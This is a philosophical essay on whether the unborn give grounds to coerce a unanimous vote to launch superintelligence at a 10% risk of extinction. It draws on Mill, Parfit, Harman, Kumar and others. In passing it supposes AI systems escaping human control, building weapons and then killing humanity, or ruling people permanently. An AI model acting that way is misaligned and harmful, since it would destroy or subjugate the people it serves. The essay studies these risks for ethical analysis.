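# Future generations and the acceptance of catastrophic AI risk: is it harm to others?

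## The question, and the ideas needed to judge it

Some of the people who build advanced artificial intelligence think it could cause human extinction. A standard complaint against them is that they are gambling with other people's lives without permission. If everyone alive gave permission, the complaint would need a different basis. The usual suggestion is future generations, who cannot be consulted and would lose everything if humanity died out. Philosophers disagree about whether this suggestion makes sense, because it is unclear how someone who never exists could lose anything.

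Suppose engineers are ready to launch superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than any human at almost every intellectual task. If they launch now, there is a 10% risk of human extinction. If they wait twenty years and spend the time on safety research, the risk falls to 5%. Every living adult studies the two options, understands them fully and votes to launch now. We will call this case the vote. A court has the legal power to block the launch and impose the wait, but its judges also voted to launch. What could justify them in using that power?

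The voters need not be reckless. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares AI development to risky heart surgery rather than Russian roulette, because the operation may kill the patient but so will the disease. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence that served human ends might cure most of what kills them. At that rate, roughly 1.2 billion people would die during a twenty-year wait, most of whom had a vote. If waiting cut the risk of extinction by five percentage points, it would save 400 million lives on average in a world of eight billion. This comparison is crude, since it assumes that the cures would arrive at once and work for everyone, but it is enough to show that sensible adults could vote to accept the risk.

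The percentages in the vote are assumed, and nobody can yet measure the real ones. Cotra points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that researchers have no settled methods for telling whether increasingly powerful AI systems would try to escape human control. They can only make judgements about particular models. In August 2026 Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, rated the risk of catastrophe from misalignment (AI systems pursuing ends their makers did not intend) as low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes examined that rating for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such damage, and little because of safeguards or training.

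A risk that is low for that reason will not stay low as capabilities grow. According to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic's July models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold for the automation of research. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants the industry to slow down. He argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI's growing role in building its successors could outpace people's ability to control the results. Who may accept such a risk, and on whose behalf, has therefore become a practical question, although none of this supports a figure of 10% or any other figure.

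### Consent and coercion

Liberal thinking about coercion often starts from the harm principle, which the philosopher John Stuart Mill set out in *On Liberty* (1859). As quoted in *Mill's Harm Principle*, he held that society may use force or pressure on people against their will only "to prevent harm to others", and that a person's own good, "either physical or moral, is not a sufficient warrant". The principle restricts only compulsion. *J. S. Mill on Harm Prevention* makes clear that Mill was happy for people to advise, warn and exhort one another about their private conduct. The judges may therefore plead with the voters without the justification they would need to give them an order.

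If the judges gave the order for the voters' own sake, that would be paternalism, which means restricting people's choices for their own good and against their wishes. Plenty of paternalism is tolerable, and few people oppose laws that require drivers to wear seat belts. But defenders of such laws usually point to some flaw in the choice they override, such as that drivers forget, misjudge small risks or copy their friends. The vote has no flaw of that sort, so the judges would have to tell billions of adults, all as well informed as the judges themselves, that they had misjudged what their own lives were worth to them.

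Mill considered a man about to cross an unsafe bridge. A passer-by who has no time to warn him may grab him, because the man does not want to end up in the river. If the man knows the bridge is unsafe, and crossing is dangerous but not certain to end badly, he alone can judge whether crossing is worth the risk, and others may only warn him. Mill made an exception for children and people not in full possession of their faculties.

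*Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) also uses an example involving a bridge. You are in a taxi with your two closest relatives when a drawbridge starts to lift, and the driver asks whether to try to jump it. Success would save five minutes, but there is a 1% chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car. Häggström assumes that any sane passenger would say no. He argues that the head of an AI company has an even stronger duty of restraint, because almost none of the people put at risk have been asked.

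But suppose the passengers say yes. Although they are being very foolish, it is hard to argue that the driver wrongs them by doing what they agreed to. An old legal maxim, *volenti non fit injuria*, holds that a person who consents suffers no wrong. Consent removes the passengers' ground for complaint, even though the crash injures them just as badly. Mill built the same idea into his account of liberty, which covers conduct that affects other people so long as they give their "free, voluntary, and undeceived consent".

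Mill did not apply this idea to every case. He denied that people could validly sell themselves into slavery, arguing that liberty does not include the freedom to give liberty up. A gamble on extinction resembles selling oneself into slavery only loosely. Extinction would also close off every later choice, but a slave contract surrenders liberty for certain, whereas the voters accept a one-in-ten chance of death in the hope of a much longer life. Patients who accept dangerous operations do the same, and no one thinks their consent is void.

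Now suppose a canoeist is under the drawbridge. If the taxi falls, it may land on her, and nobody has asked for her consent. She is a third party, meaning someone who bears a risk without being among those who accepted it. A police officer who stops the taxi can now appeal to her interests, without claiming to know better than the passengers what is good for them. Finding more passengers would not help the driver. An adult's consent removes only that adult's own complaints, so neither three people's consent nor every other adult's would cover the canoeist.

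This changes the kind of justification for coercion but doesn't settle how strong that justification is. Mill insisted that a risk to others only makes coercion an option, to be weighed like any other policy. If the chance of hitting the canoeist were one in a billion, the officer should probably let the taxi go. Scholars also dispute, as *J. S. Mill on Harm Prevention* explains, whether the harm principle covers only conduct that is itself harmful, or also harmless conduct when interfering with it would prevent harm. The dispute hardly matters for a court that blocks a launch, but it would matter to a government that wanted to restrict early, harmless research because of what that research leads to.

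In the real world, billions of living people have never agreed to any risk from AI, and many would refuse. (Whether each of them should have a veto is a separate difficulty.) For much the same reason, Häggström has come to regard talk of remote generations as "an impractical detour". He argues that AI threatens people who are alive now, and that their deaths are reason enough to object. That seems right as advice to campaigners.

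The vote is imagined with no dissenting adults so that the unborn can be considered alone. If the unborn are a sufficient reason to stop the launch, a restriction on AI would be justified even if AI's makers persuaded everyone to accept the risk. If they are not, the objection to the gamble depends on living people refusing it, and a persuasive enough campaign could remove that objection.

### Harms, wrongs and worse outcomes

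Future generations may not be in the same position as the canoeist. A falling car would kill the canoeist, whereas extinction would prevent the people of the twenty-third century from ever existing. Explaining what is wrong with preventing their existence, if anything, requires two distinctions that everyday morality can usually do without.

Harming people is different from wronging them. To harm people is to set back their interests, and to wrong them is to violate what one owes them. These interests include more than life and limb. Mill counted theft and unwarranted invasions of liberty as harms. But The Victorian Web's *Harm as the Non-Fulfilment of Desire* observes that once the notion extends past bodily injury, it is difficult to find a stopping place that isn't arbitrary. An act that harms someone often wrongs them too, but it is possible to do either without the other. A woman who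 opens a better bakery across the street from an old one harms its baker, perhaps ruinously, but does not wrong him. A man who takes his neighbour's car without asking, and returns it washed and with a full tank before she notices, wrongs her without setting back her interests.

Both harms and wrongs matter in judging the vote. Suppose the launch has a 90% chance of going well, and it does. Someone born a century later, healthy and prosperous, could still object that the voters had no right to risk the whole future on those odds. She would be claiming that they wronged her, even though they didn't harm her. The harm principle, read literally, covers only harm, so a judge who thought the launch wronged later people without harming them would have to extend the principle to apply it. This may be a smaller extension than it seems, because Mill already let consent make a difference. Consent cancels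 wrongs but not harms, so his principle always relied on some idea of what people owe each other.

The other distinction concerns what can make an outcome worse. On a person-affecting view, an act is wrong, or an outcome worse, only because of what it does to particular people. On an impersonal view, an outcome can be worse without being worse for anyone in particular. The two views usually agree, because bad events usually have victims. But suppose a couple who would make good parents decide not to have children, so a happy child who might have existed does not. On a person-affecting view, there is nothing to regret unless the couple come to regret it themselves, since there is no child for whom things went badly. On an impersonal view, the world may be slightly worse without that life. Someone who holds this view need not blame the couple, who have reasons and rights of their own, because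 a choice that leads to a worse outcome is not necessarily wrong.

Extinction raises the same question as the couple's case, on the largest possible scale. The absence of everyone who would have lived might matter more than the deaths of everyone now alive on an impersonal view, but may not matter at all on a person-affecting view.

Bostrom uses "person-affecting" more narrowly, for a perspective that considers only the interests of existing people. The broader usage suits the vote better because it can include a person who does not exist yet but will, whatever the judges decide. Bostrom's argument can favour so much risk because his narrower perspective excludes future generations by design. He says that existential risk becomes a central concern once they are included.

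Impersonal views are hard to reconcile with Mill's harm principle. If extinction is bad but bad for nobody, then preventing it does not prevent harm to others, and the principle does not permit the judges to use coercion to prevent it. They would need some other justification. States sometimes coerce people to protect things that are not obviously anybody's interests, for example when they forbid the owner of a medieval chapel to knock it down. The same disagreement arises over whether such laws protect the chapel itself or only the people who like to visit it.

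### The order of the questions

The judges in the vote would benefit from taking their questions in a fixed order, starting with those that need the least philosophy. If they answer "no" to one, the remaining justification changes, but the inquiry continues.

1. Who, apart from the voters, does the launch put at risk? Children now alive are the plainest case, since they exist and had no vote. If some third parties will exist whatever the court does, the harm principle applies to them in the ordinary way and the argument moves on to numbers. If they are few, a case for stopping the launch has to lean on people whose existence depends on the decision.

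2. Can a choice harm people who owe their existence to it? Twenty years of delay would change who meets whom, and so who is born, which makes it hard for those born after an early launch to say that waiting would have been better for them. This is the non-identity problem. If the answer is yes, these people count as third parties under the harm principle. If it is no, the launch might still wrong them.

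3. Can anyone wrong people who will never exist at all? If so, extinction has an immense number of victims besides the dead. If not, the empty centuries afterwards have no victims, and Mill's principle is silent about them.

4. Are there reasons against extinction that name no victim? A "yes" gives the judges grounds to act, but they must then defend coercion for the sake of something other than harm to others, and a strict follower of Mill will refuse. A "no" leaves them with the third parties they have already found.

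5. How much do the surviving reasons weigh? They have to justify the deaths that a twenty-year wait would bring, and all they can buy is five percentage points. Reasons too light for that might still rule out a launch at 30%.

6. What do living people want for later generations? Most adults may care a great deal whether humanity continues. In the vote they have already taken that into account, so to enforce the wish against them would be paternalism again. Outside the vote, where nobody has asked them, it is evidence of what they would refuse.

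7. Who may act for the unborn? A good reason to stop the launch does not show that these judges, or anyone, have the authority to stop it. If nobody does, the reason still bears on how each adult ought to have voted.

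## Sorting the people an AI catastrophe would affect

"Future generations" can mean a baby who will be born next spring or someone who will never be born because humanity has died out. An argument about the baby may fail when applied to someone who never exists. The judges in the vote can avoid much of this confusion by sorting the outcomes first and then the people, because the kind of catastrophe determines who will be alive to suffer it.

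Everyone might die at launch, or so soon afterwards that the interval makes no difference. Bostrom assumes this in his simplest model, where a launch carries some risk of "immediate universal death". Everyone might instead die some years later, for example if AI systems spent a decade building up factories and weapons before they turned on people. Or humanity might survive in a condition it could not escape, ruled by AI systems or by whoever controlled them, and perhaps in misery. The 10% in the vote covers only extinction, so lasting subjection would be a further risk on top of it. (AI systems might also outlive humanity and have lives worth caring about, which mainly affects how much a lost future weighs.)

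The table leaves out adults, because they agreed to the risk, and sorts everyone else into four groups. The first is children now alive, who had no vote. The second is people who will be born after the decision but before the catastrophe. The third is people who will be born later into a damaged world, if humanity survives in a bad state. The fourth is merely possible people, who could have existed but never will, given what the judges choose.

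| | Everyone dies at launch | Everyone dies some years later | Humanity survives in subjection or misery |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Living children** | They die without having had a vote. | They die without having had a vote, some of them after growing up. | They spend the rest of their lives in it. |
| **People born between the decision and the catastrophe** | They die young, but hardly any exist unless the launch comes long after the decision. | They die young, and there may be more than a billion of them. | They spend most of their lives in it. |
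| **Later people in a damaged world** | There are none. | There are none. | They spend their whole lives in it, but may owe those lives to the launch. |
| **Merely possible people** | They never exist, and may be unable to have a complaint. | They never exist, and may be unable to have a complaint. | Those who would have lived in a better world never exist, and may be unable to have a complaint. |

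### Living children

A six-year-old could be in the back of the taxi when the adults tell the driver to jump the drawbridge. Unlike the canoeist, she is inside the car, but she hasn't agreed to the jump. A police officer could stop the taxi for her sake without disrespecting anyone's judgement about their own life. At recent birth rates, more than two billion children are in her position with respect to AI risk. The harm principle seems to cover them without any philosophical argument about the unborn.

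Children are still a borderline case, because adults accept risks on their behalf all the time. In *Energy Policy and the Further Future*, the philosopher Parfit describes a surgeon deciding whether to perform an operation that will save an unconscious patient's sight but leave a scar on the patient's face. Parfit thinks the surgeon may operate without consent, because he knows the operation will not be worse for the patient. Parents authorise operations on small children for much the same reason. If the launch were in children's interests, the voters could say they had decided for the children as the surgeon decides for the patient.

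Launching the AI now probably isn't in most healthy children's interests. Bostrom puts the death rate of healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries at roughly 0.07% a year. A child who faced that rate throughout a twenty-year wait would have about a 1.4% chance of dying before the launch, and then a 5% chance of dying in it. That leaves a 94% chance of surviving both, compared with 90% if the launch happens now. Someone of eighty is unlikely to live through the wait, so launching now gives them a better chance of survival. Bostrom notes that the young can tolerate longer delays than the old.

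So a vote could serve most voters' interests and still be bad for their children. A parent who voted to launch in order to live longer would not be acting as the surgeon does. But children's interests differ too, and a child with an incurable cancer might have more to gain from an early launch than almost anyone. People may also vote with their relatives in mind. Grandparents may want to wait for their grandchildren's sake, while grandchildren may want an early launch so that their grandparents can be cured. Bostrom suspects that these concerns roughly cancel out.

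Giving children a veto would be a mistake. In twenty years every child now alive will be old enough to vote, but by then there will be a couple of billion new children, and the same will be true at any other launch date. A rule against imposing risks on children without their consent would forbid the launch forever, along with most of what governments and parents do. Children's interests have to count in the decision even though children can't consent, and in the vote those interests count in favour of waiting.

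### People born before the catastrophe

Suppose voters approve a launch that will take place ten years later. *How many people die and how many are born each year?* (Ritchie and Mathieu, 2023) gives 132 million births in 2025 and projections of around 135 million a year for the next two decades. About 1.3 billion people who did not exist at the vote would therefore be born before the launch, equivalent to about a sixth of the present world population. Some would die in early childhood, but nearly all would be alive at the launch, the oldest aged nine or ten. If the launch carried a 10% risk of extinction, the expected number of deaths among them would be about 130 million.

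Parfit argues that we can owe something to people who do not exist yet. If someone leaves a man-trap on their land and it maims a five-year-old ten years later, they are to blame, although the child did not exist when they left it there. He makes the same point about a technician who is too lazy to check a tank of nuclear waste, which leaks two centuries later and kills thousands of people. Parfit assumes that these same people would have been born whether or not the technician checked the tank, so the technician's laziness is worse for them.

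tlevin (2022), in *Common-sense cases where "hypothetical future people" matter*, gives the opposing view a less comfortable form. A hiker drops a glass bottle and leaves the pieces. Ten years later the hiker returns to the spot, sees a child cut herself on them, and anxiously asks how old she is. She is eight. The hiker is relieved, since she had not been born when the bottle broke, and drops another one. The relief is absurd, and it would be no less absurd in the voters' case.

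The size of this group depends on timing. Statistics Times (2025), drawing on United Nations data, reports 362,737 births a day, or 15,114 an hour. If the launch came a week after the vote and killed everyone at once, about 2.5 million of the dead would have been born since the vote. If it came an hour after the vote, the number would be about 15,000, and if it came immediately, zero. The vote as originally described is a decision to launch now, so this group almost disappears if death is sudden.

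If a launch today led to everyone's death ten years from now, the dead would include the 1.3 billion people born in the meantime, just as they would if the launch were delayed ten years and killed everyone at once. The size of this group depends on the time between the decision and the deaths, whether that time comes before or after the launch. If the launch is still ten years off, the adults can vote again the day before, with better evidence, and take account of the children born since, but another vote is useless if the launch has already happened and can't be undone.

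The same arithmetic creates a difficulty for the judges. At 135 million births a year, a twenty-year wait would add about 2.7 billion people, and exposing them to a 5% risk they had never accepted would cause 135 million deaths on average. If any catastrophe would be sudden, launching now would kill almost nobody born after the vote. Judges who justified the wait solely for the sake of people born after the vote would be choosing the option that endangers more of them. The judges could reply that most of these people would not have existed without the wait, so they have no reason to wish it had not happened. That may be right, but it depends on an answer to the non-identity problem.

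That problem doesn't arise for everyone in the group. The roughly 100 million babies born in the first nine months after the vote will already have been conceived, so the decision can't affect who they are. Those born before the catastrophe can complain of being killed as children, whatever one thinks about the moral status of a foetus. For later conceptions, small changes in timing can change who is born. Parfit mentions the British miners' strike of 1974, which made television close down an hour early, altering the timing of thousands of conceptions. The proportion of people who owe their existence to a decision grows, he says, "like ripples in a pool", and he thinks it plausible that after two centuries it would include everybody. A worldwide vote on human extinction would disrupt more people's routines than the strike did, so the proportion would probably grow much faster.

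### Whose agreement would be enough

The people born in between also show why agreement at the time of a decision can be too little. Finneron-Burns (2017), in *What's wrong with human extinction?*, approaches extinction through contractualism, the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's theory that an act is wrong if every principle allowing it could be reasonably rejected by someone. She considers four possible objections to extinction: that it would prevent millions of people from being born, that rational life and civilisation would be lost, that existing people would suffer pain or death, and that it would involve various psychological traumas. She accepts only the objections about pain, death and trauma. (Her reasons for excluding people who never exist are a separate matter.)

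Suppose astronomers find an asteroid that will kill everyone in sixty years, and every adult agrees not to divert it. By the time it strikes, many of those adults will be dead, and most of the people it kills will have been born after the decision. The adults' unanimous decision does not answer these people's objection to dying. Or suppose one generation agrees to bear only infertile children. The human race then ends with those children, perhaps without anybody dying early, but they have to live through the end and may suffer as a result.

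If the only objections to extinction are the pain, death and trauma it causes, those objections belong to the people who go through it, and only the agreement of everyone alive at the time could remove them. A generation cannot waive the next generation's complaints just because it is in charge when the decision is made. By this test, a unanimous vote would not be enough for a launch ten years later, because people born since the vote would not have agreed. It would not be enough even for an immediate launch, because living children would not have voted.

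The test also raises the question of whether voters can be held to their earlier choice. Someone who agreed at twenty may feel differently at thirty, with a family, as the catastrophe begins. Patients can usually change their minds until the anaesthetic takes effect, and a voter might reasonably be held to an earlier choice only if it was clear at the time that the choice could not be reversed. The vote assumes that everybody is fully informed, so perhaps they did understand this, but real people often would not.

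Only a strange case would satisfy the test completely: every living person would have to be a consenting adult, nobody could be pregnant, and death would have to follow the decision at once. One could then object only on behalf of people who never come to exist.

### People born into a damaged world

The position of later people is different if humanity survives in subjection. Parfit imagines a community that chooses a risky energy policy because it will make life slightly better for two hundred years. A catastrophe then kills and injures thousands. These victims are as real as those of the lazy technician, but they would never have been born under the safe policy. Someone born two centuries after a bad launch would be in the same situation. She could truthfully say that the voters had condemned her to live without freedom, but if they had waited, she would never have been born.

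How much this matters depends on how bad her life is. If it is still worth living, the non-identity problem applies in full. If it is so bad that it would have been better for her never to have lived, she can complain without comparing it with a better life she might have had. Even philosophers who see no reason to create happy people tend to think there are reasons not to create miserable ones.

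Thornley's *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views* describes a woman called Nikita, who imposes a small cost on people who would exist whatever she did, in order to prevent a huge number of others from coming into existence with awful lives. If the welfare of these extra people does not count, Nikita acts wrongly, because she makes some people slightly worse off for no benefit. Most people would say that she acts rightly. Many person-affecting views are therefore asymmetric: the prospect that an extra life would be bad is a reason not to create it, but the prospect that it would be good is not a reason to create it.

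A launch that led to permanent misery would be open to objection even under many views in which the absence of future people is not regrettable. If births continued at today's rate, more than 13 billion people would be born into such a world in a single century. The judges should therefore ask the engineers for the probability of permanent misery as well as the probability of extinction.

### Arguments that apply to the wrong people

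The usual mistake is to treat all these people as one group and use an argument that works for one row of the table as if it worked for another. tlevin's examples are easy to misuse this way. They grew out of a conversation with a student who doubted that existential risk was important and cared more about hungry children today than "hypothetical future people". In one example, a new kindergarten curriculum takes six years to reach classrooms. The five-year-olds who benefit did not exist when it was written, but that would be a silly reason to switch to a curriculum for older children.

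This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that only people alive now can matter, but it does not show that it would be bad if no future people existed. The children who use the curriculum exist by the time it helps them, whereas extinction would leave nobody to help. tlevin acknowledges in a later note that improving future people's lives can be good even if creating more of them is not. The glass bottle example has the same limitation, since it supports the complaint of a nine-year-old who dies in a delayed launch but not a complaint on behalf of the grandchildren she would have had.

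Another example in tlevin's essay is a sea wall in Bangladesh that saves thousands of lives twenty years after its design. In the comments, Robi Rahman separated the benefit to the people the wall saves from the further benefit of the descendants they go on to have. Someone can count the lives saved, including those of people not yet born when the work began, and still deny that the descendants add any benefit.

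Person-affecting views differ on this. Thornley, who argues against all of them, distinguishes them by which people they treat as extra. Presentism treats all future people as extra, so of the groups in the table it gives full weight only to living children. Necessitarianism treats people as extra if their existence depends on the choice, so it includes babies already conceived at the time of the vote but excludes most of those born much later. Actualism treats only people who never exist as extra. Whether someone with a "person-affecting view" counts the 1.3 billion therefore depends on which version they hold.

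The opposite mistake is to conclude that future generations give no reason to stop a launch because people who never exist can't lose anything. Even if that premise is true, a launch ten years away could harm people who are born before it happens. These people do not fit easily on either side of Bostrom's division between existing people and future generations. In some of his scenarios the technology arrives in twenty years, by which time there would be 2.7 billion of them. Leaving them out probably makes early launches look somewhat better than they should, because these people would all be young and so best able to wait.

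## Deciding whether a choice can harm people who owe their existence to it

If the launch goes ahead and humanity survives it, almost everyone alive a century later will owe their existence to the launch. Some of them may have bad lives because of it. Whether the launch would harm those people is an instance of the non-identity problem, which Parfit made famous with examples about energy and natural resources.

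### The depletion case

A community can use up its natural resources or conserve them. If it uses them up, people will live slightly better for the next two centuries, and everyone after that will live much worse, though their lives will still be worth living. The community chooses depletion. It seems to have treated later people badly, but there is an argument that it did nothing wrong:

1. The policy changes who is born. Under depletion people take different jobs and live in different places, so they have children with different partners or at different times. After two centuries, nobody alive would have existed if the community had conserved.
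2. The lives of these later people are worth living.
3. To harm people is to make them worse off than they would otherwise have been. If the community had conserved, these people would not have been better off, because they would not have existed.
4. So depletion harms none of them.
5. An act is wrong only if it is bad for someone. Depletion is good for people in the first two centuries and bad for nobody afterwards, so it is not wrong.

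Most philosophers who study the argument find its conclusion very hard to believe. They have disputed every step, including the claim that a different conception makes a different person. Sinclair's *Why should we care if humans die out?* (2020) defends that claim with a thought experiment. Suppose that, soon after your conception, doctors had taken the egg and sperm that would have met if your parents had waited, and grown them in an artificial womb. The result would be a different person, since nobody would call your wounds self-inflicted if that person attacked you.

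The pace of AI development would affect who is born at least as much as an energy policy would. *Can We Harm and Benefit in Creating?* (Harman 2004) describes how new rules on radioactive waste would change who is born by altering household recycling, the location of power plants, the available jobs and the trucks on the road. A superintelligence that ran factories, hospitals and governments would disrupt far more routines.

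Imagine a woman, Ruth, born a hundred years after a launch that went badly but didn't kill everyone. AI systems decide where she lives and what work she does, and no human can change this. She is healthy, has friends, and is glad to be alive. If the judges had imposed the twenty-year wait, other people would be living in her century instead, probably in greater freedom. She can't say the wait would have been better for her.

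Under step 3's definition of harm, the judges can't use Mill's harm principle on Ruth's behalf. Wolf (2009), in *Do Future Persons Presently Have Alternate Possible Identities?*, reaches the same conclusion about climate policy. Limits on emissions restrict people now alive. If the people who later suffer from a hotter climate would not have existed under those limits, the limits seem to prevent no harm to anyone, and Mill's principle would then forbid the limits.

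### Authorising a launch and carrying it out

People who die in a catastrophe have a stronger claim than Ruth does. Treating the decision to launch and the launch itself as a single act makes this easy to miss.

Suppose the voters approve a launch that will take place in ten years. Sam's parents meet while working on the project, and he is six when the launch kills him. If the voters had chosen to wait, his parents would never have met, so the vote did not make him worse off. But by the morning of the launch Sam is already alive, and he will grow up unless the engineers go ahead. The launch therefore harms him in the ordinary sense. Introducing a couple does not give anyone the right to kill their son, so it makes no difference that an earlier stage of the project brought Sam's parents together.

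So judges who can stop the launch on the day can do so for Sam's sake without solving the non-identity problem. What if they have to act ten years earlier, when blocking the project would mean that Sam never exists? If police arrest a man who plans to poison a nursery school's water in six years' time, people might stay up late to watch the news of the arrest, so that different children are conceived and attend the school. We would still say that the police prevented harm to others, because they prevented a poisoning, even though they also changed which children would have drunk the water.

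The case is harder if the launch happens today and AI systems kill everyone ten years later, because there may be no later human act to call off. A girl conceived after the launch would owe her existence to the same act that led to her death. In *Harming and Procreating*, Hanser (2009) offers a way to explain how the launch harms her, by separating whether someone suffers a harm from who is responsible for it.

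Hanser applies this to Parfit's risky energy policy, in which a community buries nuclear waste where it knows there will eventually be earthquakes. Centuries later, radiation leaks and injures and kills people who would otherwise have lived longer and healthier lives, so the leak harms them. The community is responsible for the leak, so the community harms them too. Similarly, the girl would have lived longer if the AI systems had not attacked, and the people who released those systems knew they might. They knew of only a 10% risk, but a driver who takes the same chance of hitting a pedestrian is still responsible if he hits her.

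A defender of the launch could reply that it also gave the girl several good years. The philosopher Seana Shiffrin's answer, which Hanser finds perhaps the most persuasive available, is that rescuing people from something worse can justify harming them without their consent, but giving them an extra good usually can't. For example, you may break an unconscious man's arm if that is the only way to save his life, but not to help him win the lottery, even if the prize would more than make up for the pain. Existence is more like the lottery prize, since the girl was not in any trouble before she existed. If Shiffrin is right, the years the launch gave her do not justify the risk of killing her.

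Separating the decision from the launch also helps with the worry that a twenty-year wait would endanger the children born during it. A launch at the end might kill some of them, but the wait itself would not. The judges can, without contradiction, impose the wait and leave open whether anyone may launch afterwards. If they also set a launch date, they become partly responsible for the launch's victims, just as the voters would be responsible for Sam's death.

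None of this helps Ruth, who never had any freedom to lose. Hanser thinks that harm typically consists in losing a basic good, such as sight, and that someone who has always lacked it has not been harmed in that way. Particular events in Ruth's life may still harm her, for example if the AI systems move her away from her friends. And if human rulers control those systems, they harm her every day that they refuse to release her. But her main complaint is about the condition she was born into, and if the launch had not created that condition, she would not have been born.

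### Harm as a bad state

Perhaps people can suffer harm without being worse off than they would have been. In one of Shiffrin's examples, someone drops a gold bar from the sky as a gift and it hits you on the head. You keep the gold and are better off overall, but the donor has still harmed you. Shiffrin thinks harms are conditions that are bad in themselves, such as pain, broken limbs and disabilities. In her view, they all involve a serious conflict between a person's will and their experience or circumstances.

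Harman takes a similar view. On her account, an act harms people if it causes them pain, early death, bodily damage or deformity, even if they would not otherwise have existed. She measures harm against a healthy human life, whatever the alternative would have been for the person. The best argument for this approach comes from surgery. A surgeon who removes an appendix cuts a hole in the patient's abdomen, which needs a justification even though the patient will be better off. Harman's explanation is that the surgeon harms the patient but has a good enough reason.

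Harman's list is mostly about health, and Ruth is healthy. Shiffrin's account fits her better, because her circumstances conflict with her will. But if the AI systems had raised Ruth so skilfully that she never wanted to choose anything for herself, that conflict would disappear. The harm would seem to disappear with it, although many people would think that this made her situation worse.

A threshold avoids that result. According to *The Nonidentity Problem*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Rivera-López holds that creating someone harms them if their quality of life falls below some normal level, and Meyer has defended a related view. Ruth's life might well fall below it, whether or not she minds. But it is hard to decide where the threshold lies. If AI systems made people twice as healthy and ten times as rich but left them no say in anything, it is unclear whether their lives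 would be below normal. A launch that left everyone just above the threshold would also harm nobody on this view, even if life would have been much better after the wait.

Views without a threshold have the opposite problem. They imply that every conception leads to some harm, because everyone feels pain and eventually dies. In the vote, there would then be harms on both sides, since millions of people born during the wait would develop diseases that an early, successful launch might have cured. If the bad states of later people count against the launch, these people's illnesses have to count against the wait.

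Harman points out that existence brings benefits whichever policy we choose. Different people will exist under the dirty policy than under the clean one, but both groups would enjoy their lives. These benefits roughly balance, so we are left weighing the additional harm under the dirty policy against some inconvenience to us. By this reasoning, Ruth's pleasures can't excuse the launch, since the people born if the launch were delayed would have pleasures too.

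Hanser objects that justification does not work like this. Suppose you can save only one of two drowning people, and you can save the second only by breaking her arm. Saving the second is surely permissible. But under Harman's method, the benefits of saving each life cancel out, which leaves only the broken arm and makes saving her impermissible. The objection seems sound against the simple balancing argument but weaker against Shiffrin's view, because saving a drowning woman prevents something worse from happening to her, while creating Ruth does not prevent anything worse from happening to Ruth.

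Many more people, or far fewer, might live after a launch than after a wait, and then the benefits of the two choices would not even roughly balance. Harman, in *Harming as Causing Harm*, thinks the hard cases are those in which refraining would benefit nobody, as when a couple decide whether to have a child at all. She argues that when we do not know which choice would lead to more people, this uncertainty makes the harmful act wrong. The judges do not know whether a launch that humanity survives would lead to more people than a wait. They know that extinction would leave no descendants, but it would also put no later person in a bad state.

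These views would let the judges apply Mill's principle more or less literally to a bad but survivable world, so preventing Ruth's subjection would count as preventing harm to others. The judges would still have to decide which bad states to count, and to be fair to the sick people on the other side.

### Wronging people by putting them at risk

Perhaps the voters could wrong Ruth without harming her. Whether they wrong her matters even if everyone can agree that the world would be better without her subjection. One reason, as Sinclair notes, is that people take duties not to harm others much more seriously than duties to do good. Murder is far rarer than failing to give to charities that save lives. If later people's interests only give us a reason to make the world better, living people's claims may routinely come first.

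In *Risking Future Generations*, Kumar (2018) tries to give later people claims as strong as those of the living. He begins with a driver who speeds past a parent teaching a child to ride a bicycle. The car misses them both, but the driver still wrongs them by exposing them to a serious risk for no good reason. Kumar thinks a community that buries dangerous waste for a slightly higher standard of living wrongs later people in the same way, even if the waste never leaks.

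Nobody in particular seems to be at risk from buried waste, because the people who will live near it owe their existence to the decision to bury it. Kumar replies that we always judge risk for a general type of person, never for a person described in every detail. The risk that you will die on a motorway, for example, is the risk for drivers of some general type. Suppose doctors tell a couple to take a drug for six months before conceiving, to avoid severe birth defects. The couple ignore the advice and have a healthy baby. Kumar says that they put their child at risk and were lucky, even if later tests show that this child never carried the dangerous mutation.

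He combines this with Scanlon's contractualism. To decide whether someone could reasonably reject a principle, he considers what people in that person's position typically have reason to want, such as safety from injury. He can do this before anyone knows who will be in that position. Ruth is in the position of someone who will live after the launch. People in that position have strong reasons to want to run their own lives, so they have an objection to any principle that lets others gamble with those lives.

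Parfit thought people like Ruth would waive such an objection. He imagined that his mother could have avoided giving her child a life-shortening condition by delaying conception, and said he would not regret her choice or complain about it. Kumar answers that people can blame those who made a decision even if they are glad of its result. Ruth can be glad she exists and still resent the voters' indifference to whoever would have to live in her world.

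This seems right about blame, but the argument also depends on Kumar leaving an interest in existing out of the list of things that people in Ruth's position typically want. If he included it, a principle forbidding the launch would be terrible for Ruth, since it would prevent her from existing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a related doubt about children who could have been conceived only through an infertility treatment with side effects. Such a child has the usual reasons to dislike the side effects, but the treatment does not obviously wrong them.

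Kumar leaves out an interest in existing, which also limits how his argument applies to the vote. The voters would be risking both that later people live in subjection and that they are never born, but only the first counts as a risk to someone in Ruth's position. If the launch went well, a free and prosperous woman born in the same century could complain, on Kumar's view, that the voters had risked subjecting her, but not that they had risked preventing her birth. He also accepts that a choice can be wrong because of the risks to people in a given position without having wronged anyone, if nobody turns out to occupy that position.

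It also does not follow that the vote wrongs Ruth. Under Kumar's theory the judges can consider her complaint, but they would still have to weigh it against other people's. The benefit of taking the risk in Kumar's example is a slightly higher standard of living, whereas the vote would give many elderly people their only chance of surviving for long. They too could object to a principle that made them wait. Kumar would discount Ruth's objection by the probability of subjection, which is not specified in the vote. If subjection were very unlikely, the old people's objection might be stronger than hers.

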